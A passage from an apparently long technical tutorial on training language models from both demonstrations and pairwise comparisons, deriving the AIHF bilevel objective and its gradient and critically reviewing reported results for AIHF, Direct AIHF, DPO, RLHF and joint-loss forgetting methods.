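$$\max_{\phi}\; w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi^*_\phi(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \pi^*_\phi = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

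The first line is the upper level, which selects the reward that best explains both datasets, with a weight $w_1$ on the demonstrations. The second line is the lower level, which constrains the policy to be the KL-regularized optimal policy for that reward. The demonstrations affect the reward only through this policy. A reward fits them well if its optimal policy assigns them high probability.

If $w_1=0$, the two levels separate, so one can fit the reward to the comparisons first and then optimize a policy for it, as in the second and third stages of RLHF. If $w_1>0$, every change to the reward changes the optimal policy and therefore the fit to the demonstrations.

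If both networks could represent any function, solving this problem exactly would give the same policy as minimizing the combined loss with $\lambda=w_1$, because the DPO substitution replaces $r_\phi$ by $\beta\log(\pi^*_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ without changing either term. The two formulations can still differ on responses that the data don't cover. In the earlier example with responses $a$, $b$ and $c$, a policy could minimize the DPO loss while producing the worst response, $c$, half the time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version in which the reference policy never produces $c$. The DPO loss still allows a policy that produces $c$, but the lower level of AIHF rules it out because the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of zero by a finite factor. If the reference policy sometimes produces $c$, the comparison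 of $a$ with $b$ gives no information about the reward of $c$, and the outcome depends on how the reward network generalizes.

### The gradient of the demonstration term

Problems with one optimization inside another are usually expensive, because differentiating the upper level means working out how the solution of the lower level responds to $\phi$. Here the lower level has a closed-form solution, which makes the derivative simple. The log-probability of a demonstration is

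$$\log\pi^*_\phi(y\mid x) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\phi(x), \qquad Z_\phi(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The first term does not depend on $\phi$. Differentiating the last one gives an average over the optimal policy's own responses:

$$\nabla_\phi\log Z_\phi(x) = \sum_{y'}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y')/\beta}}{Z_\phi(x)}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big].$$

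Writing $L_1$ for the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, we get

$$\nabla_\phi L_1 = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;y'\sim\pi^*_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big].$$

Following this gradient raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers the reward of responses the policy generates. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, each with an adjustable reward. The derivative with respect to A's reward is the share of A among the demonstrations minus the probability of A under the policy, all divided by $\beta$. If 70% of the demonstrations are A and the policy generates A half the time, A's reward rises until the policy also generates A 70% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues' rule for taxi routes is the special case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features.

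The policy's samples serve as a normalizing constant. Raising every reward by the same amount doesn't improve the fit, because the samples' rewards rise by that amount too.

Li and colleagues state this gradient in a lemma without the factor $1/\beta$, although their own proof ends with it. The algorithm uses the lemma's version, so an update with weight $w_1$ on the demonstrations follows the gradient of an objective with weight $\beta w_1$. Suppose there are 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, and $w_1=2$ so that each observation counts once. With $\beta=0.1$, the algorithm would weight the demonstrations as if there were only 1,000 of them. The omission is harmless if $\beta=1$ or if developers tune $w_1$ anyway. It would also be harmless if the comparison term divided rewards by $\beta$, because the same factor would then multiply both gradients and only change the step size.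 Li and colleagues write the comparison term that way in one formula, but not in the algorithm.

### The algorithm, step by step

AIHF alternates between the two levels. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Improve the policy for the current reward model, for example with PPO.
2. Draw a demonstration $(x,y)$ and sample a response $y'$ from the policy.
3. Draw a comparison $(x,y_w,y_l)$.
4. Compute the update direction for the reward model,

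$$g = w_1\big(\nabla r_\phi(x,y)-\nabla r_\phi(x,y')\big) + \big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))\big)\big(\nabla r_\phi(x,y_w)-\nabla r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where the prompt in the second part is that of the comparison.

5. Change $\phi$ by a small step in the direction $g$ and return to step 1.

Because each iteration draws one item from each dataset, the relative size of the datasets enters only through $w_1$.

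Although the two parts of $g$ look alike, only the comparison part has a factor that shrinks towards zero as the reward model becomes confident in the correct ranking of a pair, leaving that pair with little further influence. The demonstration part keeps pushing the two rewards apart until the policy's outputs change. If the policy stayed fixed, the reward gap could grow forever, so the algorithm has to go back to step 1.

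The exact gradient needs samples from the optimal policy for the current reward, but step 2 uses the policy from step 1, which may not be optimal yet. This can distort the reward. Suppose the reference gives A and B equal probability, and reinforcement learning moves the policy's log-odds only half as far as is optimal for the current reward. If we train on demonstrations alone, the reward stops changing only when the policy's samples match the demonstrations. The policy is then correct, but the reward gap between A and B is twice what it should be, so the reward would not fit comparisons of the same responses.

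Zeng and colleagues' version of the algorithm handles the unbounded reward gap by applying $\log\sigma$ to the difference between a demonstration's reward and a sample's, as the Bradley-Terry loss does for comparisons. This makes training easier, but the update is no longer the gradient of the demonstrations' likelihood. With two responses and only demonstrations as data, the policy settles where its odds relative to the reference equal the demonstrators' odds relative to the reference, raised to the power $1/(1+\beta)$. If the reference gives A and B equal probability and 70% of the demonstrations are A, the policy settles at 68% A for $\beta=0.1$ and 60% for $\beta=1$. The distortion is minor for the small values of $\beta$ common in practice.

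Step 1 takes the most compute because the policy has to generate text in every iteration. Li and colleagues could not run PPO for their 7-billion-parameter model on eight 40-gigabyte A100 processors. Instead, they sampled several responses to each prompt from the policy, scored them with the reward model and ran DPO on the best and worst of each set.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that if the reward model's step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of iterations, the bounds on two averages over the run shrink at the rate $K^{-1/2}$. The first is the average of the largest difference in log-probability between the current policy and the optimal policy for the current reward. The second is the average of the expected squared length of the upper level's gradient. With enough iterations, the policy therefore stays close, on average,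 to optimal for the current reward, and the reward approaches a stationary point, where no small change to $\phi$ improves the fit to first order.

A stationary point is the best fit if the reward is linear in its weights and each response counts as a single action, because the joint log-likelihood is then concave. With a neural reward model, it may not be. The theorem also concerns only the fit to the data, so it does not imply that the learned reward is close to the one people hold, that it generalizes to new prompts, or that joint training works better than training in stages.

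The proof's assumptions also fit text generation poorly. One is that the process can get from any state to any other. In text generation, a state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and since the text only grows, no state recurs. The proof also assumes that step 1 updates the probability of every action in every state by an exact formula, whereas PPO adjusts a network from samples. The bound on the gradient contains the square root of the number of states times the number of actions. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ different ten-token responses, so the bound is too large to be informative. The proof is better read as a check that alternating between the two levels is sound in small problems.

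### Two responses under joint and sequential learning

Li and colleagues use an example to explain why joint training should help. Two responses, A and B, are equally good. They set $\beta=1$ and assume a uniform reference for the joint method. A is the response in 50 of 100 demonstrations and wins six of ten comparisons.

In this setting, joint learning adds the demonstration and comparison counts together, so the policy writes A with probability $(50+6)/(100+10)=56/110$, or 0.51. The sequential pipeline first fits an SFT model to the demonstrations, which gives A a probability of 0.5. It then fits a reward gap of $\log(6/4)\approx 0.41$ to the comparisons and uses it to reweight the SFT model. This multiplies the even odds of A by $6/4$ and raises its probability to 0.6, the same value the comparisons alone would give.

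The table adds Li and colleagues' mirror image of this case, and a third case in which both sources favour A.

| A among demonstrations | A among comparison wins | Joint | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 6 of 10 | 50 of 100 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 60 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Joint learning averages the two proportions, weighting each by its number of observations. Sequential learning multiplies the two odds and ignores the number of observations, so 6,000 wins in 10,000 comparisons would produce the same 0.60 in the first row as 6 wins in 10.

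This makes the sequential estimate noisy when either dataset is small. With 100 demonstrations and ten comparisons, if A and B are equally good, the standard error is about 0.05 for the joint estimate and about 0.17 for the sequential estimate, which is slightly worse than using the ten comparisons alone. The sequential result in the first two rows is therefore an error, because a small, noisy dataset overrides a larger one.

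If both datasets grew without limit and still showed 60%, the third row would stay at 0.60 for joint learning and 0.69 for sequential learning. Whether 0.69 is wrong depends on why the demonstrators wrote A more often. If they did so because A has the higher reward, the comparisons measure the same preference again and sequential learning counts it twice. If A only came to mind more easily, the comparisons are the only evidence about the reward, and 0.69 is the probability of A under the KL-regularized optimal policy for a reference of 0.6 and a reward gap of 0.41.

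Developers may prefer 0.69 even on the first interpretation. RLHF is usually meant to produce good answers more often than the demonstrators did, and a policy that matches them at 60% does not. On this view, the pipeline's second stage is supposed to improve on the demonstrations. The double counting is then a crude way to make the policy favor good answers more strongly, and lowering $\beta$ after estimating the reward would do the same thing more explicitly.

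The pipeline's first stage can be called a prior in the sense that the SFT model is a prior over *responses*. The model reflects the proportions of the demonstrated responses but does not reflect the number of demonstrations. A Bayesian could instead use the demonstrations to form a prior over *rewards* and update it with the comparisons. This multiplies the two likelihoods, so the most probable reward is the joint estimate if the initial prior is flat. DemPref, the robotics method described earlier, updates beliefs about rewards in this way. The pipeline can therefore be a legitimate use of the demonstrations as a starting point, but it is not Bayesian learning about the reward.

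The gap between the methods grows as $\beta$ falls. For the third row with DPO's default of $\beta=0.1$ and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model, the pipeline multiplies the SFT odds by $1.5^{10}$ and produces A with probability 0.99. Joint learning stays at about 0.60 because of the temperature problem from the previous section. This problem is serious for AIHF because, with a small $\beta$ and plenty of demonstrations, the comparisons can hardly move the policy away from the demonstrated proportions.

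In Li and colleagues' second example, there are 50 possible responses, but the 2,000 demonstrations include only the first 45. Annotators compare every pair 200 times. The SFT model gives the missing five a probability of zero, and since the pipeline only multiplies that probability, they stay at zero however often they win. Joint learning recovers them. A language model never assigns exactly zero, but a milder form of the same problem occurs for responses that are very rare under the reference.

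The example is less favourable to joint learning than it first appears. The true rewards are so similar that each response should have a probability of about 2%. Demonstrators who followed these rewards would have produced the five missing responses about 200 times in total, so the example violates the demonstration term's assumption that demonstrators follow the true rewards. Joint learning works despite this because there are 245,000 comparisons, more than a hundred for each demonstration. If each pair had been compared only twice, with one win each, the joint estimate would give each missing response a probability of about 0.9%, less than half of what it should be.

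### Results on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data

Li and colleagues' main comparison with RLHF used Anthropic-HH, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements on responses from 52-billion-parameter language models. They used 10,000 preferred responses as demonstrations and other pairs as comparisons. The policy was Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and the reward model was Pythia-1.4B. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, beaver-7b-v3.0, scored the final responses. They ran each method three times.

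| Training data | RLHF | AIHF |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | 0.710 ± 0.085 | 1.167 ± 0.157 |
| 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons | 0.896 ± 0.095 | 1.190 ± 0.069 |

AIHF scored higher in both settings, and the ranges do not overlap. Doubling the number of comparisons raised RLHF's score by 0.19 and AIHF's by only 0.02. This is consistent with demonstrations supplying information about the reward that RLHF has to get from comparisons. AIHF also beat RLHF with policies of 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

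However, besides using demonstrations, AIHF keeps updating its reward model against the policy's latest responses, while RLHF freezes its reward model before reinforcement learning starts. If the policy starts producing bad answers that the reward model overrates, AIHF can lower their reward in the next iteration. Part of the gain may come from these repeated corrections, which are useful even if the demonstrations are only a rough guide to quality. An RLHF baseline with fresh comparisons of the policy's responses would help separate the effect of the corrections from that of the demonstrations.

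The demonstrations are also unusual because each is a model's response that an annotator preferred to one alternative, rather than the best answer a person could write. If a model draws both responses in a pair independently, the probability that a given response is the preferred one is twice its probability under the model, times its chance of beating another draw. Selection can therefore at most double a response's frequency. AIHF's demonstration term is based on a much stronger link to the reward, in which a response's frequency grows exponentially with its reward. These demonstrations probably differ from Pythia-1B's own text mostly because a model 52 times as large wrote them. Imitating a larger model is a sensible way to improve a small one, but improvement from doing so is weak evidence that demonstrations reveal what people value.

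All of the scores also come from one reward model, so a method can score well by matching that model's biases. A difference of 0.46 on its scale does not translate directly into how often people would prefer the higher-scoring responses.

AIHF's policy also stayed closer to the SFT model it started from than RLHF's did. Li and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which they had also used for SFT. That fits the previous section's point that demonstrations the reference has already learned from only pull the policy back towards it, as a regularizer would. In the third row of the two-response table, using the SFT model as the reference would make the joint estimate 0.61, compared with 0.69 from the comparisons alone.

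### Does the reward model improve?

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test, on the reward model itself. They compared a reward model trained on comparisons alone with one trained on both comparisons and demonstrations, using RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses to a prompt higher. Both started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and the demonstrations came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues that another chat model generated. According to Zeng and colleagues, the second reward model was trained to score each demonstration above a response from the base model, which is close to the automatic comparisons that Ibarz and colleagues used in Atari games. Since the negative examples came from the base model rather than a changing policy, the test isolates the contribution of the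 demonstrations better than the HH experiment does.

| RewardBench category | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.11% | 94.41% |
| Chat Hard | 56.58% | 55.37% |
| Safety | 63.69% | 63.98% |
| Reasoning | 69.22% | 76.75% |
| Average | 71.15% | 72.63% |

The average rises by 1.5 points, entirely because of reasoning. Averaged over the other categories, the reward model that also used demonstrations scores about half a point lower than the one that didn't. If demonstrations generally revealed what annotators value, chat scores would probably have improved at least a little, since UltraChat consists of chat. The pattern suggests that the demonstrations taught the reward model something specific, perhaps to recognize orderly solutions, but one training run per method isn't enough to establish that.

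Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that a model can still learn from demonstrations after SFT. They took the Mistral model, which had already been through SFT on UltraChat, and applied only the demonstration half of the algorithm, without any comparisons. After two rounds, its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations marked out of ten, had risen from 5.37 to 6.60. SFT had evidently not matched the demonstrations exactly, and a reward model could still detect differences between them and the policy's responses.

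With both kinds of data, the 7-billion-parameter AIHF policy averaged 64.75% on six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, against 63.19% for DPO. More than half of the difference comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Variants without a separate reward model came within half a point of AIHF. This experiment adds little to the comparison with RLHF, because Li and colleagues' RLHF baseline was zephyr-7b-beta, a public model trained with DPO.

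### Experiments where the true reward is known

In language experiments, nobody knows whether the demonstrations and the comparisons reflect the same reward. In Li and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots they do, because both datasets were generated from a reward computed by a program. Li and colleagues trained an expert on this reward and saved copies during training. The best copies supplied 10,000 demonstrations, and the mediocre and poor ones supplied 20,000 comparisons. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the demonstrations earned about 11,600 points on average, against 9,400 for the preferred behaviour in the comparisons and 7,200 for the rejected behaviour.

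AIHF outperformed RLHF on all three robots, even though it started from a random policy and RLHF started from a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning failed to improve RLHF's starting policy. RLHF's reward model was trained only on mediocre and poor behaviour, so it had no data on which differences matter among good behaviour. AIHF's reward model was also trained on the demonstrations, which supplied that data. These experiments are the clearest evidence that demonstrations can add information about a shared reward, but their design favours AIHF because the demonstrations cover a range of quality that the comparisons do not.

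An experiment with film reviews uses the same design, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At almost every distance from the reference policy, AIHF earned more of the true reward than the baselines. With only 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons, its reward model's scores for the policy's reviews also closely tracked the classifier's scores, whereas RLHF's did not. This matters because a reward model that incorrectly scores its own policy's output will push further training in the wrong direction.

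### Later work

Zeng and colleagues' tutorial presents AIHF as a framework that covers many other methods. It shares several authors with the original paper and reprints the RewardBench results, so it is not an independent replication. Two later methods learn a reward from demonstrations alone. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) reports improvements over baselines on reward-model and language benchmarks. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) cites the combination of demonstrations and preferences as an existing approach, but restricts itself to demonstrations and a small set of features that people can inspect. Both support the claim that demonstrations contain information about a reward, but neither tests whether that information improves on what comparisons already provide.

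Surveys show the same division. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) has a section on learning reward models from demonstrations, which it argues can provide richer supervision than preferences in personalized or open-ended tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, still describes the sequential pipeline, in which the reward is learned only from comparisons.

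## Adding the likelihood of separate demonstrations to DPO

Li and colleagues also propose a version of their method with no reward model, *Direct AIHF*. It trains a single policy to maximize

$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

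This is the combined loss with its sign reversed and $w_1$ in place of $\lambda$. The demonstrations and comparisons are separate datasets, so the likelihood term adds responses that no annotator compared with others. Liu and colleagues' objective has the same form, although they derive it from pessimism about the reward.

The formula printed in the paper swaps the two reference probabilities, dividing $\pi(y_w\mid x)$ by the reference probability of $y_l$ and $\pi(y_l\mid x)$ by that of $y_w$. This would reverse the role of the reference, because the policy that fits the comparisons would be proportional to $e^{r/\beta}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which favours responses with a low reference probability. The swap is presumably a misprint, since the paper's next objective contains the same term with the right indices.

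### Why removing the second level loses nothing in principle

Li and colleagues say that they obtain this objective by relaxing the constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward. But if the policy can take any form and a whole response counts as one action, this constraint already holds for any policy $\pi$ that gives positive probability to every response the reference can produce. Let $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Reweighting the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives back $\pi$, so $\pi$ is the KL-regularized optimal policy for the reward $r$.

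The converse is the familiar DPO substitution. For any reward $r$, the one-level objective at the optimal policy for $r$ has the same value as the two-level objective at $r$. Each candidate solution of one problem has a counterpart in the other with the same score, so the best solutions match too. (With finite data, the best policy may give some responses a probability of zero, which would take a reward of minus infinity. The two problems then share a best value that finite rewards approach but never reach.)

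The gradients agree as well, which is less obvious, because AIHF has to sample from the policy and Direct AIHF does not. AIHF's demonstration gradient raises the reward of a demonstration and lowers the reward of the policy's own responses. If we substitute the implicit reward, the average over those responses becomes

$$\beta\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x) = \beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x) = 0,$$

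since the probabilities always sum to one. Only the gradient of the demonstration's own log-probability remains, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A separate reward network needs samples for normalization, whereas a language model's probabilities are already normalized.

If AIHF still performs better than Direct AIHF, the cause must be the limits of the networks, the optimization, or the extra prompts and fresh responses that AIHF trains on. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for comparisons alone. With unlimited data and exact optimization, RLHF and DPO have the same solution if both the reward and policy networks are expressive enough, although they may approach it at different rates. Any remaining gap comes from networks that cannot represent the right reward or policy.

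A limited policy can create such a gap. For example, annotators might prefer long answers for one prompt and short answers for another, equally strongly, while the policy network can learn only one length preference for both. If nine-tenths of the comparisons concern the first prompt, the policy learns to favour long answers, because DPO fits all the comparisons at once. A separate reward model can learn both preferences correctly, and if reinforcement learning then uses the two prompts equally often, the policy stays neutral about length.

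### Results with Pythia and Mistral

The experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data tested RLHF, AIHF, DPO and Direct AIHF. Results from all four methods make it possible to distinguish the effect of the demonstrations from that of a separate reward model. Each cell of the table gives the score for 5,000 comparisons, then the score for 10,000.

| | Comparisons only | Comparisons and 10,000 demonstrations |
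|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | DPO: 0.463, 0.474 | Direct AIHF: 0.752, 0.798 |
| Separate reward model | RLHF: 0.710, 0.896 | AIHF: 1.167, 1.190 |

Adding the likelihood term to DPO raised the score by about 0.3 in both settings, much more than scores varied across the three runs of each method. This increase is the best evidence for Direct AIHF, subject to the previous section's reservations about these demonstrations and this scoring model.

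AIHF scored a further 0.4 higher than Direct AIHF. The two objectives have the same ideal solution, so this gap is not evidence that the two-level objective uses demonstrations better. RLHF also beat DPO, by 0.25 and 0.42, though neither learns about the reward from demonstrations. AIHF's advantage therefore more likely comes from two features it shares with RLHF, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters and training on the policy's own responses. With 10,000 comparisons, Direct AIHF scored lower than RLHF, so the likelihood term did not make up for lacking these features.

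On the six benchmarks for the Mistral model, Direct AIHF averaged 64.29%, which is 1.1 points above DPO and about half a point below AIHF. Its entire lead over DPO came from TruthfulQA, where it scored 60.03% against DPO's 53.17%. On the other five benchmarks, its average was 0.05 points lower than DPO's. The TruthfulQA improvement probably did not come from information in the demonstrations, because SPIN, a self-play method that Li and colleagues trained on demonstrations alone, scored 43.66% on that benchmark, barely above the starting model's 42.96%.

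### Six effective demonstrations out of 208,000

The Mistral runs used 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons, so the joint likelihood implies a weight of about 3.4. Li and colleagues report results for weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The table also includes their DPO baseline, which corresponds to a weight of zero if the other settings were the same.

| Weight $w_1$ | Effective number of demonstrations | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | Mean of the other four | Mean of all six |
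|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0 | 53.2% | 39.2% | 71.7% | 63.2% |
| 0.0001 | 6 | 60.0% | 39.8% | 71.5% | 64.3% |
| 0.001 | 61 | 58.7% | 36.8% | 71.8% | 63.8% |
| 0.01 | 611 | 57.6% | 36.6% | 71.7% | 63.5% |

The smallest weight scored best and produced the headline result. It gives the likelihood term as much influence as about six demonstrations. Even the largest weight was 340 times smaller than the joint likelihood implies. Direct AIHF has the right form for a shared-reward objective, but these weights are so small that they would fail the count test even after any reasonable correction for repeated judgements.

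It is also odd that such a small weight makes any difference. At the start of DPO training with $\beta=0.1$, the loss pushes up the log-probability of a preferred response with a coefficient of $0.1\times 0.5=0.05$. The coefficient for a demonstration was 0.0001, which is 500 times smaller, yet the average score was 1.1 points higher than DPO's.

A weak push could matter because comparisons leave the total probability of the compared responses undetermined, so the DPO loss does not oppose changes to it. But a push this weak would take a long time to have much effect, and the Mistral runs used a low learning rate. A difference in some other training setting, or chance, is at least as plausible an explanation.

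### Why might a small weight work best?

Response length partly explains why some developers give the demonstration loss a tiny weight. At an average loss of one per token, a 400-token demonstration has a total loss of 400, while the DPO loss starts at $\log 2$, or about 0.7. The tiny weight makes the two terms similar in size.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a search of this kind, although its likelihood term uses the preferred responses from the comparisons. It tested weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that 0.03 worked best on AlpacaEval 2. It stopped at 0.5 because that weight made the two terms about equal at the start of training, and it argues that a regularizer should not dominate. This implies an initial likelihood loss of about 1.4, which is plausible for an average per token but far too low for a sum over a whole response. For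 a 400-token response, a weight of 0.03 on the average equals a weight of 0.000075 on the sum, which is close to Li and colleagues' best value.

The length of demonstrations explains why developers might choose such a weight, but does not justify it as a count of evidence. In the joint likelihood, a long demonstration should contribute the sum over all its tokens. Even if we averaged over 400 tokens and otherwise counted each demonstration once, the weight would be equivalent to $3.4/400=0.0085$ on the sum, which is close to 0.01, the worst of the three values.

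The starting model may also explain the small weight. The Mistral model, which also served as the reference, had already learned from UltraChat, the source of the demonstrations, so the demonstrations had less evidence to add and a small weight would make sense. They could still add some, though, since Zeng and colleagues later improved the same model with UltraChat demonstrations.

A temperature mismatch would also favour small weights. In the earlier example, the true reward gap is 1, and demonstrators and annotators both choose the better response 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, adding the likelihood term at a weight of 3.4 reduces the estimated gap to 0.10, while weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 give estimates of 0.87, 0.99 and 1.00. The error shrinks with the weight, so we would expect the ordering in the table if demonstrators and annotators shared one reward but demonstrators wrote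 less consistently than the plain likelihood assumes.

The benchmarks may also be too insensitive to rank the weights. Increasing the weight a hundredfold changed the average by only 0.8 points, and TruthfulQA and GSM8K account for all of that change. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, before allowing for variation between training runs. UltraChat consists of dialogues, but none of the six benchmarks measures conversation quality. *UFT* (2024), which trains on instruction and preference data through a single implicit reward, reports similarly small differences on the same six benchmarks. A Mistral model averaged 63.17% after supervised fine-tuning alone, and between 62.84% and 63.23% after three kinds of preference training.

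These explanations could all be true, and the ablation cannot distinguish between them. A more informative experiment would start from a reference model that had not learned from the demonstrators' answers, try weights from zero to beyond 3.4, and ask people to judge the responses. If the best weight were still near zero, the most likely explanation would be either the demonstrators' temperature or a failure of the shared-reward assumption.

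### Joint training as a trade-off between two goals

Research on forgetting uses the same sum of losses but justifies it differently. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, treat performance on demonstrations and on comparisons as separate goals. A model that trains on one dataset after the other gradually loses what it learned first. They argue that DPO's reference policy cannot prevent this, because the comparisons cover different prompts from the demonstrations. Adding a likelihood term on separate demonstrations also constrains the policy on the demonstration prompts, which is useful regularization whether or not the demonstrations reveal a reward.

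Developers can minimize $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives the combined loss, with a weight of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ on the likelihood term. The minimizer for any such $\alpha$ is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy improves one loss without worsening the other. Developers choose $\alpha$ according to how much they care about each goal, so every value is legitimate. But under the shared-reward model, the number of observations determines the weight, regardless of the developer's priorities.

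The two views also lead to different predictions. If the same reward generated both datasets, the temperatures match, and the policy is flexible enough, then with unlimited data a single policy minimizes both losses and there is no trade-off between them. If a trade-off persists as the data grow, at least one of these conditions fails. Some trade-off is expected in a finite dataset because sampling noise alone makes the two minimizers differ.

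Fernando and colleagues study a simplified model, a softmax over scores that are linear in the weights. They prove that on some datasets, running DPO first and supervised fine-tuning second leaves the weighted sum of the two losses above its minimum by an amount that does not vanish, however long each stage lasts. They also prove that a method called ALRIGHT avoids this problem. At each step, ALRIGHT updates on the DPO loss with probability $\alpha$ and on the demonstration loss otherwise. After $T$ steps, its expected distance from the minimum is at most of order $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. ALRIGHT also takes less computation than minimizing the sum directly, which took up to 58% longer than sequential training for Llama 3 8B.

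Another of their methods, MAXRIGHT, measures how far each loss is from its own minimum, multiplies these distances by $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and updates on the loss with the larger result. This makes sense for balancing two goals but not for combining evidence, because the importance of an observation should not depend on how well the model currently fits it.

The Llama experiments used 24,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 and 6,000 comparisons from human feedback data. GPT-4 Turbo then judged how often each model's answer beat the preferred response in the comparison dataset.

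| Weight on the likelihood term | Effective number of demonstrations | Sequential | Sum of losses | ALRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18,000 | 57.2% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1 | 6,000 | 65.6% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
| 1/3 | 2,000 | 59.4% | 88.4% | 87.3% |

(Sequential training has no weight. Its rows divide the training between the two stages in the same proportions.)

Counting each observation once would require a weight of 4, so the first row passes the count test. This result depends on whether the loss uses whole-response log-probabilities, as the paper's formula does. Training libraries often average over tokens instead, which would make the effective numbers hundreds of times smaller.

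The results give little guidance on the best weight. When the losses were summed, the win rate rose as the weight fell, but ALRIGHT showed no such pattern. At a weight of 3, the win rates from these two ways of minimizing the same objective differed by more than six points.

Joint training clearly beat sequential training in this setting, but the reason may be style. The sequentially trained model answered a question about what goes in a tackle box with "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The jointly trained models gave orderly lists of equipment. Since GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and a version of GPT-4 judged the answers, a model that kept GPT-4's style had an advantage. Joint training's win is good evidence of less forgetting, but it is little help in determining whether the demonstrations and the human comparisons reflect one reward.

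Later work has kept this interpretation. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists joint training among the remedies for forgetting, alongside averaging model weights from before and after RLHF.

### Changing the data instead of the weight

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) examines how many demonstrations and comparisons to collect when the total is fixed. It covers summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics, with up to 20,000 examples for each task. The results show how the value of each kind of data changes, but they do not determine a weight for a joint loss because the study ran supervised fine-tuning first and DPO second.

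With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. Above that, the share of comparisons in the best mixtures grew with the number of examples. In three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. Leaving out demonstrations hurt results, especially in mathematics, where allocating less than 10% of the budget to them improved results by 15 to 20%.

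To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers to mathematics problems. The untrained base model often gave an answer without any steps. DPO alone encouraged some step-by-step reasoning but did not teach the required format, whereas training on a few demonstrations before DPO did. Lowering $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference, also helped slightly.

This pattern suggests that the first demonstrations are valuable mainly because they produce a reference model that already writes the right kind of answer. Comparisons can then distinguish better answers from worse ones. The Mistral model in Li and colleagues' experiments had been trained on the demonstrations before Direct AIHF began, so it is less surprising that the best weight on them was then close to zero.

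## Training demonstrations to win against the model's own samples

A likelihood term raises the probability of a demonstration and lowers the combined probability of all other responses, without singling out one as the loser. Several methods instead have the model write its own response to the same prompt, then train on the pair as if an annotator had preferred the demonstration. One loss can then handle both demonstrations and preference pairs. However, the label on such a pair records who wrote each response, not which response someone preferred.

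### Where the losing responses come from

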